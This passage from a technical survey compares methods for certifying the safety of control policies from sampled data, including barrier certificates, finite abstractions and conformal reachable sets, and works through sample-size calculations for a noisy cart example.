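The verifier first draws N states at random and records N̂ next states from each. The average of B over these next states stands in for the expected value. If the variance of B at the next state is at most M̂, which grows with the noise, the average has a variance of at most M̂/N̂. By Chebyshev's inequality, it then misses the true expectation by more than δ with probability at most M̂/(N̂δ²). Keeping this probability below β_s requires

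N̂ ≥ M̂/(δ²β_s).

The verifier adds δ to each average, so that an error of this size cannot hide a violation.

The next step is to solve a scenario program, an optimisation problem that imposes the conditions only at the sampled states. Let K be the largest amount by which any condition fails there, including the condition (1 + cH)/q_max ≤ λ. The program chooses λ, c and the coefficients to minimise K. If the minimum K* is negative, every condition holds at every sampled state with a margin of at least |K*|.

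The program checks the conditions only at the sampled states. For the states between them, a general theorem on scenario programs bounds the probability that a new random state violates some condition by more than K*. With confidence 1 − β, this probability is at most ε, which is roughly proportional to (Q + 3)/N, where Q + 3 is the number of unknowns in the program and N is the number of samples.

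Suppose that at some state a condition fails by K* + v. If L_x is a Lipschitz constant for the conditions, they fail by more than K* everywhere within a distance v/L_x of that state. Let G(r) be the smallest probability that a random state lands within a distance r of any given point. The failing ball has probability at least G(v/L_x), which cannot exceed ε, so v is at most L_x G⁻¹(ε). The verifier therefore certifies the policy if

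K* + L_x G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

The stated confidence is 1 − 3β − β_s, with β multiplied by three because the conditions change abruptly between the initial, unsafe and remaining regions.

### The slack as a margin

The slack −K* has the same role in this test as the margin Δ has for rollouts. It measures by how much the best certificate satisfies the conditions, and it has to exceed the allowance for unseen states. If the slack is zero or negative, no number of samples is enough.

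Halving the margin quadruples the number of rollouts regardless of the dimension n, but the effect of halving the slack depends on n. For states drawn uniformly from a box in n dimensions, G(r) is proportional to rⁿ, so N grows as (L_x/slack)ⁿ. Halving the slack therefore multiplies N by 8 for a system with three state variables and by 4,096 for a drone with twelve.

A shorter paper, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), applied an earlier form of the method to one heated room. The longer paper has three case studies. The table lists all four case studies and the total number of transitions each certificate requires.

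| System | Steps | States × noise draws at each | Transitions | Certified bound on q | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heated room | 3 | 1.02 million × 4,445 | 4.5 billion | 10% | 99% |
| Three connected rooms | 3 | 6 million × 400 | 2.4 billion | 20% | 99% |
| Car keeping its lane | 3 | 6 million × 3,000 | 18 billion | 20% | 90% |
| One room, controller designed from the data | 60 | 1.5 million × 833,330 | 1.25 trillion | 20% | 95% |

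These sample sizes are very large for such weak bounds. From a single starting state, 21 rollouts without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 20%. The barrier certificate covers every initial state at once, while the rollouts cover only one. But the three rooms start at 18 °C or below and become unsafe at 29 °C, and with noise of 0.01 °C they have practically no chance of reaching that temperature within the 15 minutes tested. The actual failure probability is therefore almost 20 percentage points below the bound, yet the test passed only narrowly, with a slack of 0.46 against an allowance of 0.39.

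Part of the loss comes from the polynomial and part from the sampling. With a known model, a barrier certificate for the three rooms proves a bound of 12.5%. The sampling part gets much worse as the dimension grows. For six such rooms with the same slack and the same L_x, the formula requires about 3.6 trillion sampled states, not counting the noise draws at each state.

The method also needs M̂ and L_x, which depend on the system that is assumed to be unknown. In the three case studies of the longer paper, Salamati and colleagues estimated L_x from data by fitting a distribution to the steepest observed slopes. This estimate can be too low, and in the lane-keeping study the test would fail if the true L_x were only 3% above it.

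### A function chosen from the data

In their 2026 paper on unknown disturbances, Wu and colleagues object to this method's use of Chebyshev's inequality because it gives only a pointwise guarantee. The optimiser chooses B after the noise is sampled, and it tends to select functions whose averages happened to come out low.

A related difficulty arises even for a fixed function, because the inequality covers one state at a time while the program relies on all N averages at once. In the study of three rooms, each of 6 million averages may miss by more than δ with probability 0.5%, so the inequality allows about 30,000 such misses. Dividing β_s among the states would solve this, but it would raise the number of noise draws per state from 400 to 2.4 billion. If B is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality needs far fewer draws, because their number per state grows only with the logarithm of N.

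This gap in the proof does not show that any of the four certificates is false. The verifier can close the first part of the gap by testing the finished function on fresh noise draws, just as fresh rollouts remove the effect of choosing among policies.

Wu and colleagues instead use uniform bounds. They assume f is known, and their data are M recorded disturbances. For polynomial systems, the verifier can check an inequality at every state without sampling states, by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, with extra terms that restrict the claim to the safe set. The number of samples therefore has no factor like (L_x/slack)ⁿ.

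Two of their three bounds use a robust barrier function h, which is zero or negative outside the safe set and satisfies

h(f(x, w)) ≥ γh(x)

for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance w, with γ between 0 and 1. The certified region is the set of safe states where h is positive. From such a state, any disturbance that satisfies the inequality leaves h positive, so the system stays in the region.

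If h is linear in its m coefficients, the search is a scenario program again, this time with disturbances as the samples. It needs

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

disturbances for a new one to break the inequality with probability at most ε. The proof uses the fact that at most m of the samples determine the solution of a convex program with m unknowns. Removing any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, so a new disturbance breaks it with a probability of only about m/M.

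The second bound uses the VC dimension, which measures in how many ways a class of functions can split a sample into violations and non-violations. This number stays limited even if the class is infinite, so the correction for choosing a function stays finite too. The bound is

M ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/β) + V ln(40/ε)),

where V is the VC dimension. It is at most m if h is linear in its coefficients, but the bound also applies to other functions, provided that V is finite.

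The third bound is for the stochastic conditions from the start of this section, scaled so that λ = 1. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs. With

M ≥ (U²/τ²)(2R + √(2 ln(1/β)))²

disturbances, the true expectation of B after one step exceeds the sample average by at most τ, for every function in the class. U limits the length of the coefficient vector, and R limits the size of the polynomial terms that the coefficients multiply.

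The table compares the bounds at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 for 15 coefficients, which is how many a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has. The last row uses U = 8 and τ = 0.01, as in one of the experiments, and R = 1.

| Bound | Disturbances needed | States covered at the stated confidence | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 4,382 | All states in the certified region at once | H steps, with safety at least (1 − ε)^H |
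| VC dimension | 66,000 | Each state in the certified region separately | One |
| Rademacher complexity | 21 million | Each safe state separately | One, with safety at least 1 − c − B(x) |

The scenario bound needs the fewest samples and gives the strongest form of guarantee. For a longer horizon H, ε must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H. Keeping q below 1% over 100 steps takes about 436,000 sampled disturbances.

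The Rademacher bound needs even more samples if the safety limit is strict. Where B is lowest, its expected value cannot fall any further, so c must be at least τ. To certify a limit of 1%, the verifier must therefore choose τ below 0.01, and τ = 0.005 takes 84 million disturbances. Wu and colleagues note one case in which this approach does extend to all states and many steps. If both the system and the certificate are piecewise affine and the noise is additive, the sampling error is the same at every state.

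None of the three bounds allows for errors in f. If the verifier has estimated f from data, it has to account for those errors separately.

### What the uniform methods certified

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on ten simulated systems and compared them with a worst-case method, which guarantees safety under every possible disturbance. The first system has a two-dimensional state and a disc as its safe set. The scenario method at ε = 0.01 certified a region covering 65% of the disc, against 45% for the worst-case method. From every state in the larger region, the probability of staying in it for five steps is at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee for the smaller region is stronger, because states in it stay safe forever.

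The worst-case method found a non-empty region in three of the ten systems and the scenario method in seven. Neither method found one for a model of a jet engine, and the scenario method still failed there when Wu and colleagues raised ε to 0.99.

This is because a robust barrier function has to hold under every recorded disturbance, however rare. The cart has the same problem. At the edge of the safe set the policy moves it back by 0.1, so a push of more than 0.1 carries it outward. If even one recorded push exceeds 0.1, there is no region that the cart never leaves under the recorded pushes. At σ = 0.10, about one push in six exceeds 0.1, or about 700 of 4,382 recorded pushes. The robust method will therefore certify nothing, even though the cart leaves the safe set in only 0.26% of runs that start at 0.8.

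The stochastic conditions, which weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, did give a bound for the jet engine. Averaged over the safe set, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for one step was only about 52%. Knowing the exact noise distribution would have raised this to 53%, so nearly all of the looseness came from the certificate, not the data. The one-percentage-point difference is the allowance τ, which was about the same in the other systems.

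### Unknown dynamics and unknown noise

If f is also unknown, the verifier can no longer compute where a sampled disturbance would take the system from other states. Salamati and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to extend what they learn at the sampled states to the states between them. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee doesn't cover all of the states.

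In the simplest version, the verifier draws N random states and records one next state from each. It then solves a scenario program in which each sample is a pair of a state and a disturbance. If

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/β) + m + 1)

and the program finds a function that fits every sample, a new random pair breaks the condition with probability at most α₁α₂. By Markov's inequality, the states from which the risk is α₂ or more then make up at most a fraction α₁ of the safe set. For all the others, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

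With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, β = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, this takes about 458,000 transitions, roughly a hundred times as many samples as the scenario method needs when f is known. The guarantee is also weaker, because it can exclude up to 1% of the states and the method does not identify which ones. For the cart, they could form an interval 0.02 wide around the starting position of 0.8. The guarantee covers only one step, because a longer run can enter the excluded states. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying it at each step while the system runs, but this does not bound the violation probability over the whole horizon.

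This method certified five of nine test systems. For the first system, 15,053 transitions were enough to show, at 99.9999% confidence, that at least 95% of the safe states lead to another safe state with probability at least 95%. In a check that simulated a thousand next states from each of a million random states, every next state was safe.

The number of samples, N, still grows exponentially with the system's dimension in these tests, though far more slowly than in methods that use a Lipschitz constant. The polynomials have 2ⁿ coefficients for n state variables, and N rose from 15,053 for two variables to 114,253 for seven. For twelve it would be about 3.3 million. Wu and colleagues describe N as independent of the dimension because the dimension enters their formula only through the number of coefficients.

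The paper also corrects an earlier theorem whose proof used the same samples for two nested probability statements. As with the Chebyshev step, the error was to treat data as new after they had already influenced the result.

LUCID, a 2025 software tool by Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, also computes barrier certificates from recorded transitions of an unknown system. It uses the transitions to estimate the expected next value of every function in a large class, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and builds a set of alternatives around that estimate. The certificate must hold for every system in the set. Because the set limits the error for the whole class of functions, the optimiser can choose any of them without a further correction. A finite Fourier expansion turns the search into a linear program. The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true system. How large the set must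 be depends on the smoothness of the true dynamics, and the data alone cannot establish that smoothness.

### Why a failed search proves nothing about the policy

When the search fails, the policy may be unsafe, but there are at least three other explanations.

A policy may fail the test because the verifier has too little data. In the 60-step room study, the slack was already 0.48 with 1,000 sampled states, but the allowance for unseen states was 9.5. The policy's risk stayed the same, but the test passed only with 1.5 million states, which reduced the allowance to 0.25.

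The chosen polynomials may also be unable to express a suitable function. In the same study, Salamati and colleagues tried to prove a bound of 10% instead of 20%. K* was −0.45 with 1,000 sampled states, 0.09 with 10,000 and 2.09 with 3 million. A positive K* means that no polynomial of the chosen degree satisfies the conditions even at the sampled states, and more samples only add constraints. Yet in 10,000 simulated runs, the room's temperature never left the comfortable range. By the exact calculation for rollouts, this puts the violation probability at no more than 0.03% with 95% confidence, for starting temperatures like those in the runs.

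Finally, there may be no suitable function of any kind. At σ = 0.12, the cart has a violation probability of 0.98% and is safe, but no function that meets the three conditions can prove a bound below 1.6%. This follows from a weighted average of the third condition over the starting position of 0.8 and the positions between 0.85 and 1 that the cart can reach from there in one step. With suitable weights, the values of B at these later positions cancel, and (1 + c)/λ must be at least the average chance of leaving the safe set in the next step, taken over all these positions. That average is about 1.6%, because the cart is much more likely to leave from positions near the edge. The later positions don't affect safety over a horizon of one step, but the third condition still has to hold there.

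So with a barrier certificate of this form, the verdict for this cart would be "unresolved" even if the verifier knew the dynamics and the noise exactly, and more data would not help. Counting exits can certify the cart with about 3.1 million rollouts. A barrier function that also depends on the time step avoids the problem, because the verifier can then ignore risks that arise after the horizon.

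Other relaxations make a successful search more likely without making the policy any safer. Samari and colleagues describe k-inductive certificates, whose value may rise by a limited amount at up to k − 1 single steps as long as it does not rise overall across k consecutive steps. Salamati and colleagues consider a version in which the expected value must shrink by a fixed factor before c is added, which can give a tighter bound. This makes the search non-convex, so they try a finite list of factors and use a stricter confidence level to account for choosing among them.

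## Finite abstractions and reachable sets built from data

A barrier certificate uses the same function at every step, which is why no such certificate could prove the 1% limit for the cart at σ = 0.12. A finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and computes a separate bound for each cell and each number of remaining steps, so its bounds exclude risk after the horizon. It can also handle requirements other than staying safe, such as reaching a goal within 64 steps without entering a forbidden region.

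For each pair of cells, the verifier needs the probability of moving from one to the other in one step. It can only give an interval for this probability, because the sample is finite and the probability differs between states in the same cell. Under a fixed policy, the resulting model is an interval Markov chain. If the verifier must also choose actions, the model is an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP).

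### From counts to a verdict

*Sampling-based robust control of autonomous systems with non-Gaussian noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 100 recorded disturbances, of which 34 take the system into one cell, 18 into a second and 42 into a third. At 99% confidence for each interval, the transition probability lies between 0.174 and 0.538 for the first cell, between 0.063 and 0.363 for the second, and between 0.239 and 0.617 for the third.

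If k of N disturbances lead to a cell, the lower end of its interval is the probability at which k or more would land there with chance β/(2N). The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would land there with the same chance. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval with a stricter error level than the standard β/2 at each end. For 34 out of 100, the standard version would give about 0.22 to 0.47.

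In a small example of how such intervals lead to a safety verdict, a machine's states are divided into an inner cell, an outer cell and an unsafe cell. For now, all states in a cell have the same transition probabilities. The verifier records 1,000 transitions from each safe cell.

| From | To inner | To outer | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Outer | 600 | 300 | 100 |

For all six intervals to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the verifier allows each of the twelve endpoints a 5%/12 chance of error. A count of 100 then gives an interval of 7.6% to 12.8%, a count of 900 gives 87.2% to 92.4%, and a count of zero gives 0% to 0.55%.

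Let u(i, h) be an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe cell from cell i within h steps. It is always 1 for the unsafe cell, and for the safe cells it is 0 when h = 0. With intervals, Lu and Yi's backward recursion becomes worst-case value iteration:

u(i, h) = max Σ p(j) · u(j, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the next cells j, and the maximum over all probabilities p that lie in their intervals and add up to 1. To find it, the verifier gives every cell its minimum probability and then assigns what is left to the most dangerous cells first. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bound.

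With one step to go, the upper bound is 12.8% from the outer cell and 0.55% from the inner one. With two steps to go from the inner cell, the worst case moves to the unsafe cell with probability 0.55%, to the outer cell with 12.2% and back to the inner cell with 87.2%. The outer cell can't have its full 12.8%, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. The upper bound is

0.55% + 12.2% × 12.8% + 87.2% × 0.55% ≈ 2.6%.

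In the best case, the machine can fail only by moving to the outer cell and then to the unsafe one, so the lower bound is 7.6% × 7.6%, or about 0.6%. Ten times as much data in the same proportions narrows the range to 0.85% to 1.27%. The verifier compares the upper bound with q_max to certify the policy and the lower bound with q_max to refute it.

| Allowed violation probability | 1,000 transitions per cell | 10,000 transitions per cell |
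|---|---|---|
| 3% | Certified | Certified |
| 2% | Unresolved | Certified |
| 1% | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 0.7% | Unresolved | Refuted |
| 0.5% | Refuted | Refuted |

The observed frequencies alone give a violation probability of exactly 1%, so if the limit is also 1%, more data with the same proportions would never settle whether the policy meets it.

### Coarse cells and the cost of refining them

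In a real system the transition probabilities vary within a cell, and more data doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose one of the cart's cells runs from 0.75 to 0.85. At σ = 0.10, the chance of leaving the safe set in the next step ranges from 0.06% to 0.94% across the cell, so the verifier can certify that the whole cell meets the 1% limit. At σ = 0.12, the range is 0.34% to 2.5%, which extends from below the limit to above it, so the verdict is "unresolved" even with exact values for both probabilities.

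To certify the cart from 0.8 at σ = 0.12, the cell containing 0.8 can extend at most 0.0009 beyond it. At σ = 0.10, the cell can extend up to 0.053, 57 times as far. The tolerances for errors in the cart's coefficient differ by the same factor, because a shift in the starting position and an error in the coefficient both move the expected next position. These widths assume no sampling error, so in practice the cells have to be narrower.

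Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, bound the two kinds of error separately. The satisfaction probability computed from the abstraction differs from the true one by at most

H·δ·L·V + E.

The first term comes from the cells, where δ is the cell width, L is a Lipschitz constant for the probability density of the next state, and V is the volume of the region the requirement concerns. E is the error due to finite data. For one step of the cart at σ = 0.10, L is about 22 and V is 2, so the cells must be about 0.00017 wide to keep the first term within the margin. This is about 600 times narrower than the direct calculation requires.

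Narrower cells also need more data. In one method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the verifier repeatedly starts the system from one point in each cell and counts how often it moves to each cell. With m cells, each estimated probability must be within E/(2Hm) of its true value for the bound to hold, because m such errors can add up at each step. By Chebyshev's inequality, this takes H²m²/(βE²) transitions from each cell, where β is the allowed probability that a single estimate misses this tolerance.

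For three steps, E = 0.2 and β = 5%, a square divided into 25 cells requires 2.8 million transitions per cell, or 70 million in total. Making the cells a quarter as wide gives 400 cells, each of which requires 720 million transitions, or 288 billion in total. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the cell width from 0.4 to 0.1 in their experiments, the bounds tightened noticeably if the model was known, but the bounds from counting hardly changed because E was still 0.2.

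The relative-entropy confidence sets that Lu and Yi use would need less data, because the number of samples per cell then grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells the system can reach in one step. In d dimensions, halving the cell width multiplies both the number of starting cells and the number of reachable cells by 2^d, so the total number of samples grows by a factor of 4^d instead of 8^d. These factors are 64 and 512 for three state variables, and about 17 million and 69 billion for a drone with twelve. A common first step for large systems, according to Samari and colleagues, is to replace the system with a model that has fewer state variables and bound the difference between the two. For stochastic systems, that bound holds only with a certain probability.

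### Unknown noise, unknown dynamics, or both

When the noise is the only unknown, the controller can be designed so that coarse cells don't widen the intervals. Badings and colleagues study linear systems with known matrices and additive noise of any distribution. Their controller applies the input that would take the state to the centre of a target cell if there were no noise. The next state therefore has the same distribution from every state in the starting cell.

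Here, coarse cells instead limit the controller's options, because it may use a target only if it can reach that target from every state in the starting cell. The system also needs enough actuators to reach any nearby target, if necessary by combining several time steps. This method designs a new controller instead of verifying an existing one, because a learned policy does not aim at the centres of cells.

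In the main test, a simulated drone with six state variables had to fly through turbulence to a goal within 64 steps without entering unsafe regions. The abstraction had 25,515 cells and between 9 and 24 million transitions. Badings and colleagues started with 25 noise samples and kept doubling the number. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 75%, and the success rates in 10,000 simulated runs were consistent with the guarantees. When they used observed frequencies without intervals, the calculated success probability was much higher than the controller achieved.

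The same recorded disturbances can be reused for every target, so the number of samples does not grow with the number of starting cells. However, the theorem's confidence guarantee covers one interval at a time, and the experiments set β to 1% for each. For all 24 million intervals to hold simultaneously with 99% confidence, a verifier could divide β by 24 million, which would require about two and a half times as many samples to keep the intervals the same width.

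Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, instead study unknown dynamics without process noise. The only noise is in the measurements, and it affects the motion only through a controller that reacts to them. Gaussian-process regression predicts the next state from any starting point and gives an uncertainty that is smaller near the data. With a stated probability, the true dynamics differ from the prediction by at most a certain multiple of that uncertainty.

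The verifier applies this prediction to a whole cell and widens the result by the error bound. If the widened region lies entirely inside a target cell, the transition is almost certain. If it lies entirely outside, the transition is almost impossible. If it straddles the boundary, the interval for the transition probability runs from near 0 to near 1, and narrower cells can help. These probabilities include the chance that the regression bound fails, so the method does not separate confidence from the violation probability.

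The multiple depends on the norm of the dynamics in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which measures how large and how rough they are, and on the information gain, which measures how much can be learned about them from the data. Many earlier papers approximate these quantities roughly, which Skovbekk and colleagues point out invalidates those papers' guarantees, strictly speaking. Skovbekk and colleagues derive formal upper bounds instead. Their method sorts the starting states into those that certainly meet the requirement, those that certainly do not, and those that might. Its computing time is polynomial in the amount of data and the number of cells. The method doesn't apply to the cart, which has process noise.

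If both the dynamics and the noise are unknown, a verifier can estimate the probability density of the next state. Zhang and colleagues use a kernel estimator, which replaces each recorded transition with a small smooth bump of width h and adds the bumps together. They estimate L as the steepest slope of this estimated density, and L determines how narrow the cells have to be.

Wide bumps blur the slope, with an error proportional to h². Narrow bumps contain few transitions each. The density depends on d coordinates of the current state and d of the next, so the variance of the slope is about 1/(n·h^(2d+2)) for n transitions. The two errors balance when h is n^(−1/(2d+6)), and the total error then shrinks as

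n^(−1/(3+d)).

Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data for one state variable and a million times as much for three, whereas estimating a single frequency takes a hundred times as much. Here again, more data is needed because only smoothness is assumed.

*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) extends the work, proves the same rate for the estimated transition probabilities, and adds confidence bounds. Unlike the Gaussian-process methods the paper compares it with, its method does not require additive or light-tailed noise, so it even covers Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance. The next state must have a smooth density, which excludes systems in which some coordinates receive no noise within a single step. The proofs also assume bounds on the density's second and third derivatives, and that the starting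 states in the data are spread uniformly over the domain.

The guarantees in both papers are asymptotic, because the proofs drop terms that vanish as n grows. They describe how fast the error shrinks but do not certify a policy at any particular n. A rough estimate from the rate, ignoring constants, is about 300 million transitions for the cart at σ = 0.10 and almost a quadrillion at σ = 0.12. Counting exits takes 1,182 and 3.1 million rollouts, respectively. The extra data would produce an approximate model of the whole system, which a verifier could reuse for other starting states and requirements.

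The experiments were much smaller. For a linear system with two state variables and a horizon of three steps, Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 transitions to estimate the density. They assumed that the third derivatives of the density were at most 0.2 and obtained an upper bound of 0.0722 for L. This let them use cells 0.1 wide and keep the cell error below ten percentage points. An error of ten points would be far too large for a safety limit of 1%.

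### Reachable sets with calibrated errors

The conformal method of Ma and colleagues does not use cells. They train a neural network to predict the next state, then feed its predictions back into it, with the policy choosing each action. The verifier checks whether the error region around any prediction touches the unsafe set.

The verifier sets the size of each region using n calibration runs of the real system under the same policy. For each run, it measures the distance between the real and predicted states at step t. It then sorts the n distances from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius. A new run's distance is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the radius with probability at most α. This bound holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the regions will then be large.

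The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs of one policy from one distribution of starting states are exchangeable, but successive steps within a run are not, so the verifier has to compare whole runs. Retraining the policy after calibration, wear on the machine, or a change in where runs begin breaks exchangeability.

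The regions usually grow with the horizon because the network's errors accumulate. A longer horizon also leaves a smaller error allowance for each step. If the total allowance is 10% and the verifier splits it equally over 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%. With 1,000 calibration runs, the radius is then the second-largest distance observed. At 100 steps it is the largest, and beyond 100 steps no finite radius has the required coverage. The number of calibration runs therefore has to grow in proportion to the horizon.

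Ma and colleagues also tried giving each run a single score, the largest of its weighted errors over all steps. This method needs only one threshold, but in most of their experiments it gave essentially the same result as splitting the allowance.

They then took N new starting states and counted the share v whose regions all stayed clear of the unsafe set. Their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

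(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where δ is the error probability for the estimate of v. The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 83%, so with these settings the method can't certify any violation probability below 17%. If the same 2,000 runs were simply recorded and none was unsafe, the exact calculation for rollouts would give an upper limit of 0.15% at 95% confidence.

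The proof also assumes that the coverage holds for every fixed starting state, but the ranking argument guarantees it only on average over starting states. This can be corrected by subtracting α from the estimated share of passing starts instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. The two results are close when nearly all starts pass. The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 runs and a nominal coverage of 90%, nearly half of calibration sets would give slightly less than 90%, typically by about one percentage point, so a certificate with a stated confidence needs a small extra margin.

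The experiments covered seven control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane, flying a drone in two dimensions and in three, driving a car to a goal, making a simulated two-legged robot run, and a second two-dimensional drone task with a nonlinear limit on the distance to obstacles. Ma and colleagues trained the policy, the prediction network and a network that estimates the error regions together, and gradually lengthened the horizon.

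In the pole-balancing task, the new method still had a useful guarantee at 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had one beyond 20 steps (one second). In the drone tasks, some comparison policies had guarantees over similarly long horizons, but mostly because the drone learned to stay almost in place. The training procedure therefore made policies easier to verify. It could also directly optimise a safety measure based on the regions, which it could not do with a count of failures.

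For policies near the limit, the choice of error measure can determine whether they can be certified. From 0.8, the cart's predicted next position is 0.72, so the region around it must have a radius of at most 0.28. At σ = 0.12, 1.96% of pushes exceed that in either direction. A symmetric region therefore can't certify the 1% limit with any amount of data, because half of the errors it counts are harmless pushes towards the centre. Counting only outward errors reduces the figure to 0.98%, which is within the limit.

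### Computing time is a separate limit

Worst-case value iteration is fast relative to the size of the abstraction, but small changes to the question can make verification much harder. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) studies set-valued policies, which recommend several actions in each state and leave the choice to the user. It defines such a policy as safe if, in every model within given intervals, the policy loses at most a fixed amount compared with the best policy for that model. The uncertainty is rectangular, so the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others.

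Deciding whether such a policy is safe has been proved coNP-hard, even if the policy recommends only one action per state. For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, and no known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the input.

The difficulty comes from comparing the policy with a different optimum in each model. When the requirement is a fixed limit such as 1%, the verifier can pick the worst probabilities in each state separately, and these choices together form one model. When the optimum changes with the model, probabilities that hurt the policy may also lower the optimum, so the verifier has to consider all the states together. Song and Marrero give a three-state example in which the largest loss is about 1.63, but checking only the extreme points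 of the uncertainty set finds at most 1.43. They also derive upper bounds on the loss that are quick to compute and can certify many policies, but leave others unresolved.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a related result for policies built from Boolean formulas. Such a policy acts safely on an input exactly when its formula is true for that input, so verifying perfect safety means deciding whether the formula is true for every input, which is coNP-complete. The result extends to a non-zero error tolerance only if the tolerance is below the smallest error rate an imperfect policy can have. With 30 true-or-false variables and all combinations equally likely, that rate is about one in a billion.

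Neither theorem gives the number of samples needed. The verifier in Song and Marrero's theorem already has the intervals, and the verifier in Yao's already has the formula, so only the computation remains. Sampling can be easy even when the exact question is hard. For example, the test with 299 clean runs works just as well on random inputs to a Boolean policy, however complicated its formula. By contrast, the minimum number of rollouts derived from relative entropy applies even to a verifier with unlimited computing time.

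## How the data requirement changes with noise

More noise does not always increase the amount of data needed to verify a policy. Noise changes how often the policy fails, how much information each transition gives about the dynamics, and how tight a certificate can be. These changes can have opposite effects on the data requirement, so the net effect depends on what the verifier records and what it tries to prove.

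### The noise limit of the cart

The cart's violation probability, 1 − Φ(0.28/σ), reaches the 1% limit at σ = 0.28/2.326 ≈ 0.1204. The table shows the minimum average number of rollouts needed to decide whether the policy is within that limit, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, calculated from the relative-entropy bound for counting exits.

| σ | q | Correct verdict | Minimum rollouts | 0.198/(0.12036 − σ)² |
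|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.023% | Certified | 296 | 121 |
| 0.09 | 0.093% | Certified | 384 | 215 |
| 0.10 | 0.256% | Certified | 665 | 477 |
| 0.11 | 0.546% | Certified | 2,120 | 1,840 |
| 0.115 | 0.745% | Certified | 7,360 | 6,880 |
| 0.118 | 0.882% | Certified | 36,500 | 35,500 |
| 0.12 | 0.982% | Certified | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.13 | 1.56% | Refuted | 1,940 | 2,130 |
| 0.15 | 3.10% | Refuted | 186 | 225 |

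The last column gives a simple rule for noise levels close to the limit of σ = 0.12036. Near the limit, a small increase in σ raises q by about 0.515 times that increase, so the margin Δ is about 0.515 · (0.12036 − σ). The number of rollouts grows as 1/Δ², so it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the limit. The rule is accurate to within about 20% from σ = 0.115 upward.

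Well below the limit, noise has little effect on the number of rollouts needed. Verifying a cart that never failed would still take about 264 rollouts, so reducing σ from 0.09 to 0.08 lowers the requirement by fewer than 100. Above the limit, more noise reduces the number needed, because a policy that fails often can be shown to be unsafe in fewer rollouts.

The noise limit also depends on the shape of the distribution. With uniform noise, which has no tails, the cart's violation probability stays within 1% up to σ ≈ 0.165. For noise drawn from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, the limit is about 0.107. At σ = 0.10, this heavy-tailed noise gives a violation probability of 0.84%, and the minimum number of rollouts rises from 665 to about 20,000.

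Measurement noise brings the cart closer to the limit if the policy acts on the reading. The policy then corrects by a tenth of the reading instead of a tenth of the offset, so a sensor error with standard deviation σ_v adds 0.01σ_v² to the variance of the next position. At σ = 0.12, a σ_v of 0.093 is enough to reach the 1% limit. At σ = 0.10, σ_v would have to be about 0.67.

### Process noise also excites the system

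For a verifier that fits a model, process noise has a useful side. Suppose the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) has been running long enough for the variance V of its state to settle. Each step multiplies the variance by a² and adds σ², so V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

After n steps the least-squares error is about σ/(m√n) for states of typical size m, which here is √V. The standard error of a is therefore

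σ/√(nV) = √((1 − a²)/n).

The noise level cancels out of the standard error, because stronger noise also moves the state further. For the cart, 10,000 steps give a standard error of 0.0044 whether σ is 0.01 or 0.12. Tsiamis and colleagues credit Mann and Wald with proving that, as n grows, the error approaches a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is this standard error.

In the cart's safety estimate, more noise makes each transition slightly more useful. The verifier estimates the distance k = (1 − 0.8a)/σ from the expected next position to the edge, and an error in a shifts k by 0.8/σ times as much. When σ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the number of steps needed to estimate k to a given precision falls by about 30%. But k also moves closer to the critical value of 2.326, so the verifier must estimate it 68 times as precisely. The requirement for one long run rises from about 780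 steps to 2.5 million, almost entirely because the policy is closer to the limit.

The cancellation fails when the excitation has a fixed strength. Suppose the tester adds random inputs u(t) with standard deviation σ_u, so that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

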